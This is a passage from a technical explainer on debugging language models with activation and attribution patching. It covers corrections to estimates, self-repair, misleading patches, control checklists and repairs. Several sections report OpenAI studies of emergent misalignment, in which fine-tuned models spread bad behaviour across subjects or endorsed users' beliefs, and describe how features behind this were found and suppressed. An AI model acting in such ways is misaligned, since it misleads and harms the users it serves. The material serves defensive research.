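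Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the next term of the approximation, calculated through the whole network:

corrected effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes with each activation. For a large model this table would be enormous, but a second backward pass can calculate the product Hδ without building it. In the attention example, the extra term is ½ × 8² × 0.0170, or about 0.545. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.141 to 0.686, much closer to the true 0.964.

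The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. If s rose from −4 to 12, the true change would be 0.982 and the simple estimate 0.283, but the corrected estimate would be 2.462. Zhang and Wang reduce this problem by dividing the patch into steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

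| Model and task | Simple estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for indirect objects in two of the models but barely helps with factual recall, where researchers still need exact patches.

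One bad estimate can change which heads a researcher examines. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist of the top 20 would have left it out. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is wrong. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component where the correction was more than 0.3 times the estimate. This caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

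Exact patches can improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many of the estimates' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons, chosen to cover the whole range of estimates, and add the sample's median error to every untested estimate. They use the remaining runs to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer, this left 17% to 26% less error in Gemma-2-9B than patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are only 1% of a layer, the improvement was 14% to 18%. The sample must be representative. When they took the median error only from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine tests.

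### How OpenAI traced misaligned completions

Most of this research uses tasks with one-word answers, where the researchers already know roughly what to expect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied attribution to an actual failure at OpenAI. They studied a model that learned to give inaccurate health information during extra training and then began to behave badly on other subjects.

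They searched for features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature, is meant to correspond to one recognisable idea. OpenAI's autoencoders typically have about two million features, so testing each one separately would have taken far too much compute.

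An earlier OpenAI study compared the model before and after the extra training and looked for the features whose activity changed most. That approach needs two closely related models, and a feature can become more active without causing the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used only the misaligned model. They looked for prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs, each containing a good and a bad completion of the same prompt.

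For each feature, they estimated how much less likely a completion would become if the feature's activity in the prompt went to its average value:

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a is the activation at one prompt token in a middle layer, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. g is the gradient of the loss, and the loss is higher when the model gives the completion a lower probability. A feature therefore scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the completion more likely. This method is attribution patching, with mean ablation as the edit and the probability of a whole completion as the measure.

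They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good completion's score from the bad one's, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt tokens are identical, and copying them from one run to the other would change nothing. Only the gradients differ, so the ranking shows which features, already active before the model started its answer, favoured the bad answer over the good one.

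Many of the top 100 features had an obvious connection to bad behaviour. The words most closely associated with them included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested all 100 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. They subtracted each feature in the misaligned model to see whether its behaviour improved, and added each one in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

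Many of the features could reduce or produce misalignment in these tests. The top 100 from the older comparison of activity included fewer such features, and the average effect was smaller. This is good evidence that the ranking finds causes more reliably than comparing activity does.

They repeated the study using 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature came first in both rankings. It also had the largest effect in both tests that added features to a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on heated political writing and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text.

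Surprisingly, two such different failures share a feature, but the steering results don't show that it caused every bad answer in the original pairs. A well-behaved model steered towards violent rhetoric will look misaligned to a grader, whatever caused the first model's problems. Subtracting a feature from the misaligned model is closer to a debugging experiment, because it tests whether the failure disappears. The ranking can also miss causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that their formula works poorly where the slope is nearly flat, as in the attention example.

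### What the tools need access to

All of these methods are possible on open models because anyone can download the weights. Zhang and Wang ran their experiments with TransformerLens on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and no experiment needed more than one GPU. On the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, one correction for all the heads took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. A more thorough method, which recalculates the gradient at ten points along each head's patch, would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released software for path patching. Searching for features also requires a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model. Zhang and Wang could use ready-made ones for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each.

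The exact patches on Qwen3-32B show that the approach also works on much larger models. Correcting the estimates for one layer took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds, depending on the task. Memory becomes a problem as models grow. At two bytes per weight, 32 billion weights take 64 gigabytes, and a backward pass also needs stored activations from the forward pass. A model with several hundred billion parameters has to be split across many GPUs, and the hooks and gradients must work across all of them.

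Someone with only API access to a model sees the text it returns and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They can't read or replace activations, calculate gradients or steer with features. They can still edit the prompt and sample many answers, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its replays of Mythos 5, and delta debugging could help them find the part of the prompt that triggers a failure. They could also try to reproduce the failure in an open model and look for the cause there, but the closed model might produce the same bad answer in a different way. A customer with the same 35 pairs of answers as OpenAI could have shown that the model was unreliable, but could not have found the provocative feature.

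## Checking that the edit did not create its own effect

A search for the cause of a failure usually ends with a short list of components that change the output when edited. Some components may be missing from the list because the rest of the network compensated when they were removed. Others may be on it only because the edit triggered a computation that neither original run performed. Sumner and Zhang called this confounding in ordinary programs. Writing a run's own activations back into it doesn't catch either mistake, because both can happen even when the tooling works correctly.

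### Self-repair

Ablating the head that caused a failure may have little effect, because later components can make up for its loss, as the backup name mover heads did in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an ablation's effect the later layers undo. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output from each of 15 other prompts, one at a time.

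For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, because an ablation also removes information that later layers may use. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's contribution to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed.

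Compensation was most regular in the middle and later-middle layers. At layer 23, the direct effect on each prompt accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 2.0 to the logit would appear to contribute only about 0.6.

Some of this compensation happens without a backup, because late MLP layers often lower the logit of whatever answer the earlier layers favour. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the answer's logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 1. Removing the attention layer also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. No other layer has taken over the attention layer's role, and 2 is a fair measure of its contribution. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers in this way. A gap between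 the direct and total effects is therefore a reason to examine the later layers, but it doesn't prove that a backup exists.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They calculated

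self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens of its own training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Multiplying every ablation result by the same number therefore can't correct for self-repair.

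Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a simple rescaling. Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the model divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

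change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Zero ablation makes this worse. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

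To detect self-repair, a researcher can compare the direct and total effects, then ablate the component together with any later component whose contribution grew. If removing head A lowers the logit by 0.2, removing head B changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 0.5, B probably compensates when A is removed. The researcher can also isolate the direct effect by holding the later components and the scale S at their original values.

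### Activations that no input produces

Patching part of an activation combines pieces of two runs, and the result may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and every natural activation lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. If one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), taking the first number from the first run and the second number from the second run gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that swapping single numbers will eventually produce an off-distribution point unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

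In tests, three common kinds of edit all moved activations away from the natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding an activation from sparse-autoencoder features, and patching learned directions.

An edit that produces an unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change that layer's output, because W(h + v) = Wh.

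Grant and colleagues show a harmful case in a small network that adds up the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. A researcher subtracts the average activation for class B from the average for class A, then adds the difference to the activations for the two class B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
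| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first works only because it switches on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. That edit shows that the network can reach A through unit 3, but not how it normally reaches A.

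An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. With unit 3 switched on, the network outputs C at a context value of 0.9, although no natural activation would lead to C at that value. Testing the edit only at context values below 0.75 would not have revealed the problem.

Their remedy applies to methods that learn which direction to patch. These methods normally train the direction only to produce the desired output. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation and a natural target:

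total loss = error in the output + ε × distance from the target

The target is the average activation over real inputs with the properties the patched activation is supposed to have, and ε is the weight on the distance to that target. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate.

In a test on artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty used on its own reduced the distance to 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on the output. Accuracy stayed above 99% with both methods. The resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes not used in training. This is encouraging, but the better transfer has been shown only on artificial data.

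Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways. An average of natural activations may not be natural itself, which is one reason for caution. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A activations gives a total of 0, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

### Dormant pathways

Patching a single direction can have an effect even when patching the whole component does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers, (p, q). p depends on the input, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use q, but q is 0 on every natural input. The component therefore does not affect how the network's answer varies.

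Let the activation be (1, 0) in the donor run, which supplies the patch, and (−1, 0) in the recipient run. Copying p, q or both leaves q at 0, so the output stays the same. But the researcher may instead patch the diagonal direction, which replaces the sum p + q and leaves the difference p − q alone. The sum is now 1, from the donor, and the difference is still −1, from the recipient. The only pair that satisfies both is (0, 1). The patch has switched on q, which was 0 in both runs. In general, for a direction v of length 1,

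patched activation = recipient + (v · donor − v · recipient) × v

Makelov and colleagues then build a network in which this looks like a perfect result. It copies its input x into three units as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. If the recipient's input is −1 and the donor's is 1, patching the diagonal of the first two units gives (0, 1, −1). The output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the donor's. A researcher would conclude that the diagonal direction carries x, although in ordinary runs the output comes entirely from the third unit.

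They expected to find such directions in real MLP layers because many directions in these layers can't affect the output. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. The task was indirect object identification, and the direction was supposed to encode whether the repeated name came first or second.

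| Edit at layer 8, last token | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference, and above that it prefers the wrong name. For the MLP layer, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect where the three name mover heads attend.

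The residual-stream direction passes the test because it still has an effect after its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole stream also works. The MLP direction fails both comparisons. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the search can find an effective direction in a layer that has learned nothing about the names.

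*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by developers of distributed alignment search, objects that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output moves from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1.

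The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. If the researcher stretches it back to length 1, the patch has its full effect for both the good direction and the misleading diagonal. Without stretching, the diagonal keeps 40%, more than the good direction does. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network because the network's output is a single weighted sum. An MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

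Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share this kind of work, so removing nearly half the preference by patching one of them is significant. A 46.7% fall takes the average logit difference on this task from about 3.5 to about 1.9. That is a substantial change, but the model still prefers the right name.

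The reply's point about a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A search with that much freedom may only find a way to make the model output the donor's answer. In the experiment with names, they did test the directions on new names, objects and sentences.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about the network's geometry. The disagreement matters less for debugging, because both groups conclude that this MLP layer does little to supply the name's position in ordinary runs. A useful rule is to patch the whole component whenever a direction inside it appears to matter. If patching the direction changes the output but patching the whole component does not, the researcher needs more evidence before blaming the component.

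### Donors that carry the answer

A patch can also correct the output by copying in an answer. If a model should output "Mary" but outputs "John", copying the last layer's residual stream at the final token from any run that outputs "Mary" will fix the output without showing where the model went wrong.

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) tried to keep the edit from creating its own effect. Zhang asked three models questions about images, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" In 68% to 91% of the wrong answers, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer when Zhang applied the model's final matrix to that layer's activations. Zhang then patched in activations from questions the model had answered correctly, to see whether the middle layers controlled the final answer.

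If the donor and the recipient both have "yes" as the right answer, patching may simply copy the donor's "yes" into the recipient. Zhang therefore used only donors whose right answer differed from the recipient's. Even at the best layer and position, patching whole layers then corrected only 0 of 50 pairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B. Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers doesn't cause the final prediction.

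That conclusion is too strong for yes/no questions. Suppose the image contains a chair, but the model outputs "no". A donor with a different right answer comes from an image without a chair, for which the model correctly outputs "no". The donor's activations therefore favour the recipient's wrong answer, so the output would stay "no" even if the patched layer fully determined it. Using such a donor prevents the patch from copying in the right answer, but also makes the patch unlikely to succeed.

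A better donor would contain the same fact but give a different answer. The researcher could show the model the same image and ask whether it is free of chairs. If the model correctly answers "no", the donor contains the fact that there is a chair. A patch from this donor that changes the recipient's answer to "yes" would be much better evidence that the component carries the fact.

Zhang found one exception among single heads. Patching head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 answers, and Zhang retested it on a new sample with several controls.

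| Edit | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 2, from the donor | 16 of 50 |
| Layer 20, head 2, random numbers of the same size | 7 of 50 |
| Layer 20, head 2, zeros | 5 of 50 |
| Layer 19, head 2, from the donor | 3 of 50 |
| Layer 20, head 3, from the donor | 0 of 50 |

The location clearly matters, because patching the neighbouring head corrected nothing. It is less clear whether the donor's content matters. With only two possible answers, any edit that disrupts the wrong answer is likely to produce the right one, and random numbers produced nearly half as many corrections as the donor. The difference between the two could also be chance (p = 0.056). "Yes" and "no" were never among the five words that the head's output favoured most, so the head doesn't seem to write the answer directly.

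### A checklist of controls

Each control tests a different alternative explanation for the result of a patch.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random donor | Insert the activation from an unrelated input, then random numbers of the same size | These work nearly as well as the chosen donor |
| Same-answer donor | Insert the activation from an unrelated input with the desired answer | It works as well as the matched donor |
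| Both patching directions | Patch the good run into the bad one and the bad run into the good one | Only one direction changes the output |
| Joint edits | Ablate the component together with later ones that may compensate | The joint effect is much larger than the separate effects added together |
| Distance from natural activations | Compare patched activations with those from real inputs, and look for units that are normally silent | The patched ones lie outside the usual range or switch on new units |
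| Held-out set | Choose the component on one set of inputs and test it on another | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Whole component | If the edit changed one direction, patch the entire activation too | The direction has an effect but the whole component doesn't |

A patch that raises a warning sign can still be useful. For the John and Mary experiment, a same-answer donor could be "The teacher called on Mary. The pupil's name was". If its activation works as well as the one from the matched sentence, the component probably holds the finished answer, "Mary". That finding is valid, but the mistake that led to "John" may have happened earlier. If only the matched donor works, the component is more likely to hold something specific to the task, such as which name is repeated.

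The held-out set should differ in more than a few words. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search could overfit when its training sentences used only a few names. Including contexts where the edit should do nothing also helps, since Grant and colleagues' example shows that side effects can stay hidden in the contexts used to develop a patch.

### How models fail the controls

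In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos and other errors to school math problems that language models could solve, and kept the ones the models then got wrong. They patched activations from the run on the clean problem into the run on the altered one, one layer at a time, and counted how many failures each patch corrected.

They also ran two controls. The first patched every layer at once, which should correct nearly all the failures because the model then has clean activations throughout. The second inserted random activations. They decided to rely on the patching results only for models where the first control corrected at least 80% of failures.

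| Model | Failures corrected by patching all layers | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | No |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65% | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | No |

Half the models failed, possibly because typos often split a word into more tokens, which misaligns the two runs. In Gemma, even patching all the layers left 40% of the failures in place, so a low score for a single layer doesn't show that the layer is unimportant.

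The control affects the study's main result. Labiosa and colleagues asked whether the layers that typos change most are also the best ones to patch. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the layers that changed most tended to be the worst ones to patch, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.72. In Gemma, the correlation was +0.39, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They suspect that unreliable patching in Gemma spoiled the comparison. The negative correlations are also somewhat uncertain, because neighbouring layers behave alike, so the dozens of layers in each model amount to only about three to five independent observations.

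Qwen2.5-14B passed the first control, but random activations corrected 20.5% of its failures. Clean activations corrected 82.1% at layer 23, the best single layer, which is far more than a random disturbance would explain. At layer 47, the last layer, they corrected 26.2%, so most of the apparent effect there may not depend on the clean activations.

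## From a located cause to a repair

A component that passes every control is a cause of the failure, but it may not contain a mistake. *When Abstraction Fails* (Zeller, 2005) illustrates this with a program that sorts numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The program counts the words the user typed, including its own name, and passes the total of 3 to the sorting function as the length of the list. The function then sorts one element too many and picks up a stray 0 from the next place in memory.

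If a programmer lowers the count at the start, the zero disappears, so the count is a cause even though its value was correct. The programmer can fix the program by passing the count minus one, or by rewriting the sorting function to expect a number one larger than the list. Both work, and which one corrects the error depends on what the function's second input was supposed to mean. Zeller also changed the stray 0 to a 7 just before the sort, and the program printed 7 and 11. This confirms that the stray 0 was a cause, but the output is still wrong because the 14 is missing.

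The GCC crash involved a similar choice. Zeller points out that a change at any step of the chain would have prevented it, but a change that left the compiler unable to handle addition would not be an acceptable repair.

Patching layer 10 and patching layer 20 may both correct an answer, but a network has no specification or source line that identifies either layer as the faulty one. Developers therefore have to judge possible repairs by their effects.

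| Repair | What it changes | Main side effect | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at every run | One or more activations | It also changes runs that had no problem | Compare ordinary tasks with the edit on and off |
| Weight edit | A few weight matrices | It spills over to similar inputs | Check related facts, and compare with random edits |
| Further training | Up to all the weights | Other abilities get worse, or the old behaviour survives unseen | Run benchmarks before and after, then retrain briefly to see if the failure returns |

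### Leaving the edit in place

The simplest repair is to keep the hook that corrected the failure and run it on every input. For steering, the hook computes

new activation = old activation + s × d

where d is a feature's direction and s is the strength, which is negative if the feature should be weaker. A hook that ablates a component can stay in place too. Neither repair has to remain a hook. Setting a head's output matrix W_O to zero has the same effect as zeroing the head, and adding a fixed vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to a layer's output.

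In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested steering on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice, then steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

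Too much steering makes a model incoherent, so the experiments used the strongest setting that kept incoherence at or below 10%. That limit is reasonable for showing that a feature matters, but it is too loose for a repair because it allows up to one answer in ten to be incoherent.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a better repair, which adds back features that had become less active. One of these, the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while the other features that reduced misalignment increased incoherence. Many of the features that worked best as repairs had little effect when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. Adding back a feature can therefore repair a failure even if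 losing that feature would not have caused it.

A steered model can have a low incoherence score and still write code or do arithmetic worse than before, so these abilities need separate tests. Permanent ablation needs them too, since *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads can remove a particular capability. Ablation is better suited to removing unwanted behaviour than to correcting wrong answers, because deleting a component doesn't supply the right answer.

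### Changing selected weights

A weight edit usually has three steps, which *EngramEdit* (2026) sets out for facts. The editor first chooses a component, then works out what it should output to produce the desired answer, and finally changes its weights so that it does. Suppose W is the last matrix of an MLP layer, k is its input when the model reads the subject's name, and v is the output the editor wants. The simplest such edit is

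W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

With the new matrix, the input k gives exactly v. The output for any other input q also changes, by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k · q) / (k · k). If that ratio is 0.3 for a similar subject, its output changes by 30% as much as the output for k. ROME, the best-known method of this kind, uses statistics from many other subjects to reduce this spillover.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has a broader test for side effects. It runs the edited model on a million tokens and measures how much of the change falls on the features the edit was meant to affect. It then divides this by the result for edits to random components, so a ratio of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

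### Where patching finds a fact and where editing works

ROME's developers used patching to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether patching is a good guide for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject's name and restoring clean MLP activations, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers and measured

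edit success = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are for the false answer.

Where patching located a fact barely predicted where edits would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

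Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for patching to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and patching never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't depend only on ROME's high success rate.

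One explanation is that the residual stream is a sum. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and patching correctly finds this. An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the logit of "Paris" can change the answer even though layer 18 still adds 3 to "Seattle". Patching finds where a fact has its effect in normal runs, but an edit can work from any layer where it can override that effect. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

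### Edits that hide a fact

If an edit only overrides "Seattle", the model may still give that answer to another question. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) retrained selected components of three models to change facts about athletes and other subjects. Edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, as in ordinary patching, often lasted no better than edits to the whole model. When they instead edited the MLP layers that look up the fact, the old answer was harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half.

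Patching still helped to find some of those layers. For one dataset, Guo and colleagues used path patching to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, then used it again to find the MLP layers that feed these components. Measuring the effect on the components was more useful than measuring only the effect on the answer.

No one normally knows which weights store a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models where they did know. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing methods for making models forget.

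Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how often a randomly chosen storage weight showed more sign of editing than a randomly chosen other weight, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that was given the storage weights scored 0.915. Yet the edited models' answers suggested that the existing method had removed the addresses almost as well. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the edited models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten addresses again. The method that was given the storage weights led to the fewest leaked addresses, and two of the existing methods led to many.

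For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method usually resisted this attack just as well. Ordinary models may also spread a fact over far more weights than these models did. The evidence still suggests that the location of an edit matters more for making the change last than for changing the answer in the first place.

### Copying weights between two models

Activation patching may identify a component that only passes on a signal from elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method to look for the weights that produce the signal. The method gives the same input to a base model and a further-trained version of it, and copies one component's weights from the further-trained model into the base model.

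Suppose the extra training changed only component A, and component B passes on whatever A outputs. Both output 0 in the base model and 1 in the trained model.

| Change to the base model | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B's activation from the trained model | 0 | 1 |
| B's weights from the trained model | 0 | 0 |
| A's weights from the trained model | 1 | 1 |

Patching B's activation makes B look important. Copying B's weights has no effect, because they were the same in both models, but copying A's weights restores the signal.

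Sun and colleagues studied instructions such as writing in capital letters. For each instruction, they found an internal direction that represents it and measured how much of the gap between the two models each copy closed along that direction. In the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in earlier layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more.

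Testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days for a model with 13 billion parameters. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test.

The method needs two comparable models and can't find a fault they share. A developer whose model got worse during extra training has a suitable pair, and could copy weights from the earlier version into the failing one to see whether the failure disappears. Sun and colleagues used their scores to merge specialised models, which doesn't test this kind of repair. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) comes closer by combining causal tracing with weight transplantation to choose which layers to edit when a model should forget particular people. It reports that these layers matter for forgetting them selectively.

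### Training the model again

A developer can train the model further without locating the cause of the failure. The developer collects good answers, trains the model on them in small steps, and stops once the failure is gone, before other abilities suffer.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it for 35 steps of four examples each, fewer than 150 examples in all. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

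The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice stopped most of the malicious answers to unrelated questions but did less to undo the behaviour the model originally learned. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

A developer can also restrict training to the components that patching has located, but those components may change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on another task. Training only 800 located components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random ones. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights.

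The located components were slightly better than random ones for forgetting biology facts, with a forgetting score of 0.736 versus 0.716. Chen and colleagues attribute this to MLP layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge and changed less during training than attention did. On arithmetic, choosing the components that mattered after a full training run clearly improved the results, but this requires doing the full run first.

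### What a repair test must include

Zeller asks that a fix prevent the failure and similar failures while preserving what already works. Suppose a model says that Marseille is in Italy. A test of the repair needs several kinds of input:

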